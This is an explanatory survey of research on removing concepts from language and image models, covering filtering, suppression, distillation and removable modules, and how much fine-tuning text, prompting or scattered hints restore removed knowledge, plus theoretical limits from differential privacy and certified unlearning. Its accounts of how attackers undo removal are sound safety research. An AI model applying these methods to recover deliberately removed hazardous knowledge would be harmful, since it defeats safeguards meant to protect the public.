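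A subject also contains facts that have little to do with one another. Suppose that medicine includes 10,000 facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training, and that each takes 500 tokens to explain. Stating every fact once takes 5 million tokens. If the facts appear at random, with repeats, covering them all takes about 49 million tokens on average (the coupon-collector problem). Both totals assume that a model remembers a fact after one reading. The number of facts and the tokens per fact are invented, but the example shows how a subject can require tens of millions of tokens even if the model learns efficiently.

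Someone who wants help with one question may not need a model that knows the whole subject, and can put the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences held against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right text could often read it without the model's help.

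## Training methods that make relearning harder

Several research groups have designed training methods to make a removed concept harder to relearn. In the most successful test, fine-tuning needed twenty times as much text to restore the concept as it did after filtering alone, but that was still only about two million tokens.

### Suppression during pretraining

To counteract the medicine that a model still picks up from filtered text, Glarou and Jaggi used the removed documents as negative examples. They took the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, out of a collection of educational web pages and trained language models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program took one suppression step on the most medical quarter of the removed text. In simplified form, the step is

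θ ← θ − cη × (gradient of the average of ln π_θ(x))

This is gradient ascent, where π_θ(x) is the model's probability for the medical text x. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c enlarges the suppression step by a factor of three in the largest model and five in the smaller ones. The largest model took about 1,260 suppression steps, which added about 2% to the computation. The ordinary steps between suppression steps protected the other subjects, whereas gradient ascent on a finished model tends to ruin it.

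Glarou and Jaggi then counted the PubMed tokens that each model needed to match the unfiltered one, using the best learning rate they found. The table gives the results for their largest model (1,030 million weights). The last two columns show how much higher its loss was than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

| Method | PubMed tokens to recover | Compared with filtering | Added loss, general text | Added loss, biology questions |
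|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The suppressed model's loss on general text barely changed, so general damage can't explain its resistance to relearning. It got worse at biology, the most closely related subject, but less so than models treated with token filtering or RMU.

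Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained without most medical text, so their figure of 0.15 million tokens shows only the small benefit of adding RMU to filtering. Developers normally apply RMU to a model that knows the subject, and such models relearn faster than filtered ones.

Before fine-tuning, the suppressed model typically gave the next token in a PubMed paper about 3,100 times less probability than the unfiltered model did, while the filtered model gave it only 1.2 times less. Fine-tuning the suppressed model therefore had to undo a strong bias against medical text as well as teach the missing material. But a strong bias alone does not make relearning slow. In a model with 113 million weights, the researchers let suppression and ordinary training share the optimiser's running record of past updates. This raised the initial medical loss by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but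 relearning took almost the same amount of text because most of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps. Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression with separate records lasts longer.

The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3.1 times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20.4 times at 1,030 million. Each model was pretrained only once, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Beyond a certain point, increasing c raises general loss with little further gain in resistance.

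### What a twentyfold increase buys

Glarou and Jaggi checked whether models that had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed papers also matched it on medical questions. They tested models with 521 million weights as soon as the models reached the target. The filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 at the start. So about 120,000 tokens of medical papers had taught it to predict medical prose but had not improved its answers. The suppressed model's gap had fallen from 5.33 to 2.32 but was still larger than the filtered model's.

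They also continued fine-tuning the largest models to 16 million tokens. The suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, but it had caught up with the token-filtered one. Suppression therefore had no lasting advantage over token filtering on the questions, despite its large advantage on PubMed text.

Whether the twentyfold increase matters depends on how much text a person has. The suppressed model needs 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data. At 7,000 tokens per paper, that is about 300 papers, compared with about 15 for the filtered model. Someone with 300 papers can fine-tune the suppressed model in about 40 seconds on one H100 processor, for roughly four cents. Someone with a thousand tokens, or about two pages, has far too little text for either model, so suppression makes no difference to them.

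The increase only stops people who have more than 100,000 tokens of training text but fewer than 2.09 million. Hardly anyone is limited to that amount in medicine, because the papers are free to download, but everyone might be for a subject with only a few dozen public documents. Even then, they could train on the same documents several times, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's test used each document once.

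### Distance from the original weights

The filtered model in that experiment serves as a never-trained reference, and suppression made relearning harder than it was for that model. Erased models usually relearn much more easily than never-trained ones, as Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues showed in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, then made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises a typical airplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture.

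A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures recognised slightly fewer than half of them, and several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on them to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned all the classifiers on the retained pictures, without any of the 500. The retrained classifier stayed at about 50%, but classifiers that had unlearned the pictures through methods such as SCRUB and circuit breaking rose to nearly 100%.

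A common privacy test, the membership-inference attack, did not detect the problem. It uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a picture was in the training data. Against SCRUB, the attack was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the recovery by how far unlearning moved the weights. They measured the distance

d = ‖θ_original − θ_unlearned‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The methods that fine-tuning reversed most easily had moved the weights least. The researchers also blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. With SCRUB, every blend still worked, so no barrier separated the two models. Between the original and the retrained classifier, accuracy collapsed partway. Of the two measures, distance predicted resistance more reliably.

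This is consistent with Kodama and colleagues' results on small networks, where the erasures that fine-tuning undid had barely changed the weights. If the original solution is close to the erased model's weights and fits the retained data well, ordinary training can easily return to it.

Moving the weights further from their original values makes relearning harder. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains the model on the retained data to repair the damage. After 100 passes through the data, the classifier recognised 45.8% of the forgotten pictures, and fine-tuning on retained pictures raised this only to 58.6%. A single pass worked nearly as well, with fine-tuning raising recognition from 43.5% to 61.1%. Another version rewards distance from the original weights during training.

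Both versions make the classifier less accurate. After 100 passes, the distorted classifier scored 86.0% on ordinary test pictures, compared with about 94% for a classifier that unlearning had hardly changed. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 89.6%. The version that rewards distance also failed on a larger network when the researchers reused their earlier settings, so the method may need tuning for each model.

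How far the weights move is a useful warning sign, but it can't prove that a concept is gone. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. A developer who optimised only for distance could in principle get a high score this way without removing the concept.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

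Another way to get far from the original weights is to distill the old model into a new one that starts from random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to separate what a model does from what its weights hold.

Researchers trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched their teacher almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student built from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student was about as slow as the teacher. Two models can therefore give nearly identical outputs but differ greatly in how quickly they learn the same material through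 fine-tuning.

Developers don't normally have a teacher model that was never trained on the forget domain, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They made it with RMU, gradient difference or a method that makes predictions on the forget domain as uncertain as possible. The students learned from unlabelled text that included Korean, but the teachers' predictions for the Korean text contained little useful information. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

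The quality of the teacher limits the result. In a similar test, the researchers erased multiplication and division while trying to keep addition and subtraction. The uncertainty method cut accuracy on the erased operations from 86.8% to 1.3%, but accuracy on the retained ones also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%. RMU erased less and lost more accuracy on the retained operations, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

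Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets the amount of noise, and α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which discards the old weights. They then distilled the unlearned model into this damaged copy until it had regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or had gone through the pretraining data once. A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

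The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Lee and colleagues used a mild α of 0.25 and text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The method made RMU and the uncertainty method harder to reverse on WMDP questions. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. They think more distillation would have helped. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and unlearning the teacher first would add little to their costs.

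### Confining a subject to removable weights

A developer can also choose before training which part of the network should store knowledge of a subject, and delete that part afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic technique, which is to mask the updates from each training example so that they reach only chosen parts of the network.

Shilov and colleagues used a version of this to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units for biology. On biology articles, the whole network made the prediction, but they updated only the reserved weights. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved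 weights to zero.

Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, the same as after a strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million after a weaker one. To check whether general damage had caused this, the researchers compared the model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all had the same loss on general knowledge. The model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. By the usual arithmetic, training a model of this size on 92 million tokens of biology and an equal amount of other text would take about 13 minutes on an H100.

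The main advantage over filtering is that this method tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly update those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

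On general knowledge, the Wikipedia model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the figure was 38%, compared with 7% for the weaker filter and 67% for the strict filter, which also removes those subjects.

Roland and colleagues instead added a small module for each subject to every layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

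where h_in is the signal entering the layer, E_core is the main block, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about a subject always updates its own module, but updates the core only some of the time. One of their subjects was Lisp, a programming language. A developer could give programmers the version with the Lisp module and everyone else the version without it, from a single training run. Filtering would require a separate run for each combination of subjects.

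Models with their modules deleted resisted fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data. When half the training data had no labels, a model with deleted modules did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. The method weakened other abilities only slightly. In a test on children's stories, the model did as well on the topics it was meant to keep as an ordinary model does after 94% of its training, compared with 96% for the filtered models.

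When every document had a label, a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers trained the core on filtered data, froze it, and trained a LoRA add-on for each subject. But performance generally fell when they switched on several add-ons at once, which did not happen with the modules.

Developers need to delete a module before an open-weight release, because anyone who receives the module can turn it back on and restore its subject almost completely without any examples.

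### How hard the tests were

The studies tested very different amounts of fine-tuning. The last column compares each method with a model that never trained on the removed material.

| Method | Largest model | Strongest fine-tuning tried | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion weights | 16 million tokens | 20 times the tokens on PubMed text |
| Moving the weights (Siddiqui and colleagues) | 21 million weights | Retained pictures plus 100 of the 500 forgotten ones | Somewhat weaker |
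| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | About 2 billion weights | 8 million tokens at the best of ten learning rates on a small model; seven kinds of attack on the largest | About equal at best, on small models |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million weights | 92 million tokens of biology | About equal |
| Modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion weights | 0.5 million tokens per subject | About equal |

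The token counts can't be used to rank the methods, because filtering alone required 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test but only 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's PubMed test. Compared with these baselines, reserved weights raised the number of tokens needed by at most 8%, to 92 million, while suppression raised it about twentyfold, to 2.09 million.

The largest models also received the least fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, about 600 times the half-million that Roland and colleagues used for each subject. Roland and colleagues say their smaller amount represents a limited attacker, and they expect that much more text or computation would partly restore the removed subjects even in filtered models.

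## Inferring a withheld fact from hints

A developer can delete every sentence in the training data that states a fact and still leave many that imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can piece such hints together. They fine-tuned models on distances and compass directions from an unnamed city to other cities, and the models then named the right city 56% of the time.

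Treutlein and colleagues use the term inductive out-of-context reasoning for a model's ability to work something out from evidence scattered across its training data and use it later, when none of the evidence is in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits the broader idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on facts about an invented chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. Their training text stated outright that Pangolin speaks German, whereas Treutlein and colleagues only hinted at the facts their models had to infer.

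### The hidden city

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each under a label such as "City 50337". For each one, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They asked for the distance and the compass direction between the hidden city and each known one, phrasing each question five ways, which gave 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 examples per hidden city. Another 45 examples compared the hidden cities with one another. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so that the model could not simply match a memorised distance.

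Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were each trained on the examples once. They named the correct city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that ignored the label and always named one of the five hidden cities. The models could also answer questions about topics that weren't in the training data. When they chose a local dish from five options, with the wrong answers taken from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

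Identifying the city was easier than inferring a truly withheld fact. The model was told in every example that the labels stood for real cities. It also knew a great deal about Paris already, so it only had to learn which city the label meant, much as combining facts can link a person to an existing record.

The same hints worked less well in a prompt than in fine-tuning. An unchanged GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the examples, chosen to cover the largest known cities. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the fine-tuned models. However, the researchers did not let the models work through the geometry in writing. A current model that can write and run code would probably find the city from a few of these distances.

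### Three distances or 5,045 examples

Three exact distances are enough to locate a city. Let x be the direction from the Earth's centre to the hidden city, and u_i the direction to a known city, each written as three numbers that make a vector of length 1. If d_i is the distance between the two cities along the surface and R is the Earth's radius, then

u_i · x = cos(d_i / R)

Each distance gives one linear equation for the three unknown numbers in x. Three equations have a single solution unless the known cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator.

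With the added noise and the rounding, each distance in the experiment had a typical error of about 120 km. If the known cities lie in all directions, n such distances locate the hidden city with a typical error, north–south or east–west, of about

120 km × √(2/n)

That is 69 km for six distances, 38 km for 20 and 8 km for 500. London and Paris are 344 km apart, so six noisy distances would be enough to tell them apart about 99% of the time.

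The noise therefore accounts for little of the gap between three distances and 5,045 examples. It raises the number of distances needed from three to six, or to about 20 for a more precise location. The five phrasings and the compass questions account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of roughly 25 to 80 comes from using 500 known cities where six to 20 would be enough. Nobody knows how much of this extra data the training needed, because Treutlein and colleagues did not try to limit the number of examples and left finding the minimum to future work.

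The models used the data inefficiently. GPT-3.5's predicted distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, although an ideal calculation could have located the hidden city to within about 10 km.

The models' prior biases were a more serious obstacle than the noise. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about as far apart as London and Paris, which the models could distinguish, so the two cities were not too close together to tell apart. The researchers attribute the error to a strong bias toward famous cities, so they chose five famous ones for the experiment. An ideal learner would overcome any such bias given enough distances, but these models didn't, so a model may fail to infer an obscure fact even when the hints clearly imply it.

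### Coins, formulas and chatbots

Even an ideal learner needs many hints to infer some hidden facts. In another task, each training example reported one flip of a biased coin. A learner needs at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the probabilities they gave to the two options revealed which coin they had trained on.

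The models could also often write down the formula for an unnamed function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. One pair is enough to find a rule such as x + 14 if the learner knows that the rule adds a constant, but the models had about 5,000 relevant examples for each function. These examples contained no noise, which is further evidence that noise was not the main reason for the large training sets. The models even found x + 883, a formula that few texts are likely to contain, so this task is closer to inferring something new than naming Paris is, though the models already knew how to add.

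Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Since then, other researchers have found that narrow hints can have broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave in general as if it came from the 19th century.

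In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) put the background facts in the training data and the clues in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model up to ten replies in the style of one chatbot, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name.

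GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but not the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini could not reliably identify any of them. Choosing among three names takes only 1.6 bits of information, which a single German reply to an English question provides. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so their main difficulty was getting from the behaviour to the stored name.

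Training a model on descriptions of a withheld behaviour can also make the behaviour easier to teach later. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with a vowel, the model that had already been trained on descriptions of Axolotl adopted the style more fully than one that had not been.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Older language models could easily combine two facts given in the prompt, but could hardly combine facts they had learned separately in training. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught Llama 2 13B facts about invented people, such as that one was born in 2010 and that another was born in the same year as the first. When they asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5% of the time, no better than guessing among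 20 possible years. With both facts in the prompt, it was right every time.

After training, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of chance on all six kinds of combination tested, even when the two facts were next to each other in the training text. When the facts were in the prompt, accuracy was between 85% and 100%. Training the model to write out two people's birth years before comparing them helped, but the model still did no better than chance when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom.

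This is the reverse of the hidden-city result, where fine-tuning worked and the prompt failed. A likely reason is that the birth-year question requires the model to look up one newly learned fact to find another, whereas in the hidden-city task, thousands of distances can gradually tie a label to a city the model knows well. The prompt works better when the inference is short, because the model doesn't have to retrieve anything.

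Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that inference from hints undermines concept removal in general. Suppose a model knows that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. A developer who removes the tiger has to leave "big" and "striped" in place, or the model will lose the zebra too. A user can then restore the tiger by defining it in the prompt as a big striped cat.

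They express this as

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the concept, and X is a set of questions about it. The argument applies even to a model retrained from scratch without any mention of tigers, and therefore to withheld concepts as well as erased ones. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model, and they expect such filters to be imperfect too.

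They did not measure how well this works, and the number of words needed must depend on the concept. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger because the model already has all the concepts that make up the description. The user has to supply a withheld fact, so the model can only help apply it. That help can still be valuable, as it was when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant abstracts.

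### Reinventing algorithms

A model that could work out the missing idea by itself would need none of these hints. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights and made a separate unlearned version for each algorithm. During unlearning, a second model judged the answers to questions about the algorithm, and only readable answers that revealed nothing about it earned a reward.

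The researchers then gave the models programming problems that had time limits and called for the missing algorithm. The models could reason at length, run code and revise failed solutions. A general hint described the approach, while a detailed one explained the algorithm step by step. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

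| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no hint | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
| Unlearned, no hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| Unlearned, general hint | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Unlearned, step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |

Without hints, all three models failed every time on nine of the 20 algorithms. The general hint reduced that number to four, and with the step-by-step hint, each algorithm was recovered by at least one model. With that last hint, though, the models were mostly translating instructions into code, so the result is weak evidence of their ability to infer a withheld algorithm.

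The Moore voting algorithm is an example of an idea that models can fail to find on their own but reconstruct easily from a hint. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list while storing only one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and when it reaches zero, the next item becomes the candidate. None of the unlearned models found this method without a hint. With the step-by-step hint, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in every attempt. Before unlearning, it had succeeded in 96% of attempts without a hint.

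More feedback did not help the models find new ideas. Comments from a stronger model on its failed attempts raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but it recovered ten algorithms with or without them. Starting over seemed more promising than revising for longer, probably because a model tends to refine whatever approach it starts with.

### Whether the recovery rate is an upper bound

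Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent an algorithm. Unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, so a model that had never seen the algorithm should do no better than one that has unlearned it. Knowledge clearly remained in some cases. Gemma solved the Dijkstra problems in 52% of attempts before unlearning and in 88% afterwards.

But unlearning can also make a model worse at inventing. The judge rewarded answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, so the training discouraged the model from writing down the idea it would later have to reinvent. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving programming problems out of the unlearning data. The models succeeded when given step-by-step hints, which shows they could still write the code, but such detailed instructions might override a learned tendency to avoid the algorithm.

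General damage to the model is another possible cause of these failures. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 53.3% after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, and to 45.6% after it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform. Both are among the nine algorithms that no model recovered. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed on the same two algorithms while its mathematics score stayed within three points of its original score.

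Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues casts more doubt on the bound. They left the original models' weights unchanged and only blocked the word fragments that begin the algorithms' names. On problems that call for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, Gemma's success rate fell from 93% to zero, even though the knowledge was still in its weights. A score of zero can therefore mean that the test blocked the model's usual way of reaching an idea. A model that had never learned the name would not depend on it and might reach the idea another way.

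Larger models did better under the blocking. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights and a Gemma model with 31 billion both recovered all 20 algorithms, with average success rates of 76% and 78%. These models had not unlearned anything, so the result shows that they can retrieve stored knowledge in other ways, not that they could invent the algorithms. Even so, a sound upper bound for a model with 4 billion weights would not apply to a much stronger one.

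### Models trained on old texts

A model trained only on old texts has never been trained on later discoveries, so it can serve as a reference for any of them. Building one takes a great deal of work, but there is no easy substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

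In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They put a few Python programs in the prompts of models trained on pre-1931 text and asked for new programs. These models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, even with 100 tries at each problem. Their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to one of the examples. For example, given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

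A few examples in the prompt were enough for the models to produce a small variation on them, but not to program in general. The models' success rate rose slowly with size. Poor transcription may explain some of the gap, since models learn only 30% as efficiently from raw machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones.

A date is about the simplest thing to filter by, but later facts still got through. The 13-billion-weight model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The descriptions became harder for the models to predict starting around each model's cutoff date, so the filters mostly worked.

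Physics has been a harder test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a news report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. He gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity, and observations that later led to quantum theory. The model mostly failed to explain the observations, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

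Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that we should expect such failures. He grants that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it is structurally unable to come up with the assumptions, because too little data was available at the time to suggest them. The failure of a model trained only on old text is weak evidence for his view, since such models are also far less capable than current ones.

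In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. The disproof is better evidence about invention than a test on an unlearned model, because no training text contained the answer. It doesn't refute Zahavy, who accepts that models can reason from established premises. But an algorithm also follows from established premises, so the low recovery rates of small unlearned models are a poor guide to what the strongest models could reinvent. Even the strongest models couldn't infer a fact that doesn't follow from what they know, such as the height of a particular statue.

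## What a guarantee of removal can promise

A developer who removes a concept from a model could promise that nobody will ever recover it, that the model behaves like one that never saw it, or that restoring it will take at least a stated amount of resources. Nobody can keep the first promise for a useful model. Perfectly filtering the training data would fulfill the second, but people could still teach the model the concept. A guaranteed minimum is closest to what people worried about misuse want, but so far nobody has proved one for a large model.

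### Why nobody can promise "never"

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

Her example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that Gross keeps her height secret, that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and that somebody knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The clue reveals little without the database, but together they reveal her height. Deleting her record would not help, because the two would reveal her height even if she had never been in the database.

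The general proof uses a coded message as the clue. A useful release must answer some questions that people could not have answered in advance. Dwork imagines a helper who knows both the database and a secret, such as the bits 1011. The helper converts the release's answers into a random-looking string of the same length, such as 0110, and compares the two strings, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result, 1101, is the clue. It looks random without the release, but anyone with the release can work out 0110 and compare it with the clue to recover 1011. Moderate noise in the release does not prevent this, because the helper can use a code that tolerates errors. The proof requires the answers to contain enough unpredictable bits to hide the secret.

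A generative model is also a useful release, and its users also bring auxiliary information, in prompts or training examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a close parallel to the height example. A developer retrains a model without one person's records, a user types in that person's address and a few other details, and the model infers something about their health from what it learned about similar people. The paper also gives the real case of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of the character but did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

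Dwork's helper already knows the secret, and the clue is at least as long as the secret, so the theorem doesn't show that clues are easy to find. If a withheld fact has no connection to anything else the model knows, giving the model such a clue amounts to giving it the fact in coded form. The clue for a griffin can be much shorter, because the model already knows eagles and lions. People who ask for a griffin also usually know what one is and want a picture, whereas the theorem is about learning secrets. The theorem is therefore a good argument against promising protection from every possible hint about a concept, but it gives no estimate of how many hints a particular concept needs.

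With open weights, the promise fails for a simpler reason. People can train the model on the concept, just as they could train a network with random weights.

Creţu and colleagues point out that, for a model people can only prompt, nobody can currently test every prompt or prove that all of them will fail to produce the removed concept. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, so a single prompt has 2^262,144 possible starting points.

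A guarantee that a model will never produce something can also be the wrong goal. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may produce a phone number even if the developer deleted every copy from the training data. To rule this out, the developer would have to stop the model from writing digits. The number's owner presumably cares more about whether the model connects it with their name. Similarly, a developer could try to prevent pictures of Spiderman by removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but few people would want the resulting image generator.

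### One record or a thousand

Because she could not rule out disclosure, Dwork proposed limiting how much any one person's record can contribute to it. A program K that turns a dataset into a published result gives ε-differential privacy if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. With ε = 0.01, adding or removing a person's record can make any result at most about 1% more likely. Terry Gross might still lose her secret, but her own record would not be to blame.

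Programs can achieve this by adding random noise. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.01, the published count is off by 100 on average, which hardly matters for a count of a million but makes a count of 50 useless.

A concept usually appears in many records. If it appears in c records, the limit rises to e^(εc), because each record can contribute a factor of e^ε.

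| Records that show the concept | Limit on the change in any probability, at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 22,000 times |

Suppose a generator trained without griffins would draw a griffin once in 22,000 attempts. After training on 1,000 griffin pictures, it could draw one almost every time without breaking the guarantee. The real effect might be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

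A developer could limit the combined effect of all 1,000 pictures to a factor of 1.01 by setting ε to 0.00001. But differential privacy applies the same limit to every record, so the generator would also learn almost nothing from any other set of 1,000 pictures, such as pictures of teapots. Dwork expected the protection to weaken for large groups, since people publish statistics to show what large groups have in common. A concept is what a group of pictures has in common, so differential privacy is poorly suited to removing it.

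### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies a similar measure to deletion. Training involves chance, so a developer who retrained a model many times without the deleted records would get a range of slightly different models. An unlearning method earns the certificate if it produces nearly the same range. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, credit Guo and colleagues with introducing this idea in 2020. The formal condition is

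e^(−ε) × (Pr[A ∈ T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A ∈ T] + δ

where M is the unlearned model, A is the retrained one, T is any set of models, such as those that can draw a griffin, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, δ is negligible and 20% of retrained models could draw a griffin, then between 18% and 22% of unlearned models could.

The guarantee also covers whatever people do with the model afterwards, including fine-tuning. A certified model therefore can't be much easier to reteach than one retrained from scratch without the erased data. Ordinary unlearning can fail to meet this standard, because fine-tuning on some erased facts can bring back others.

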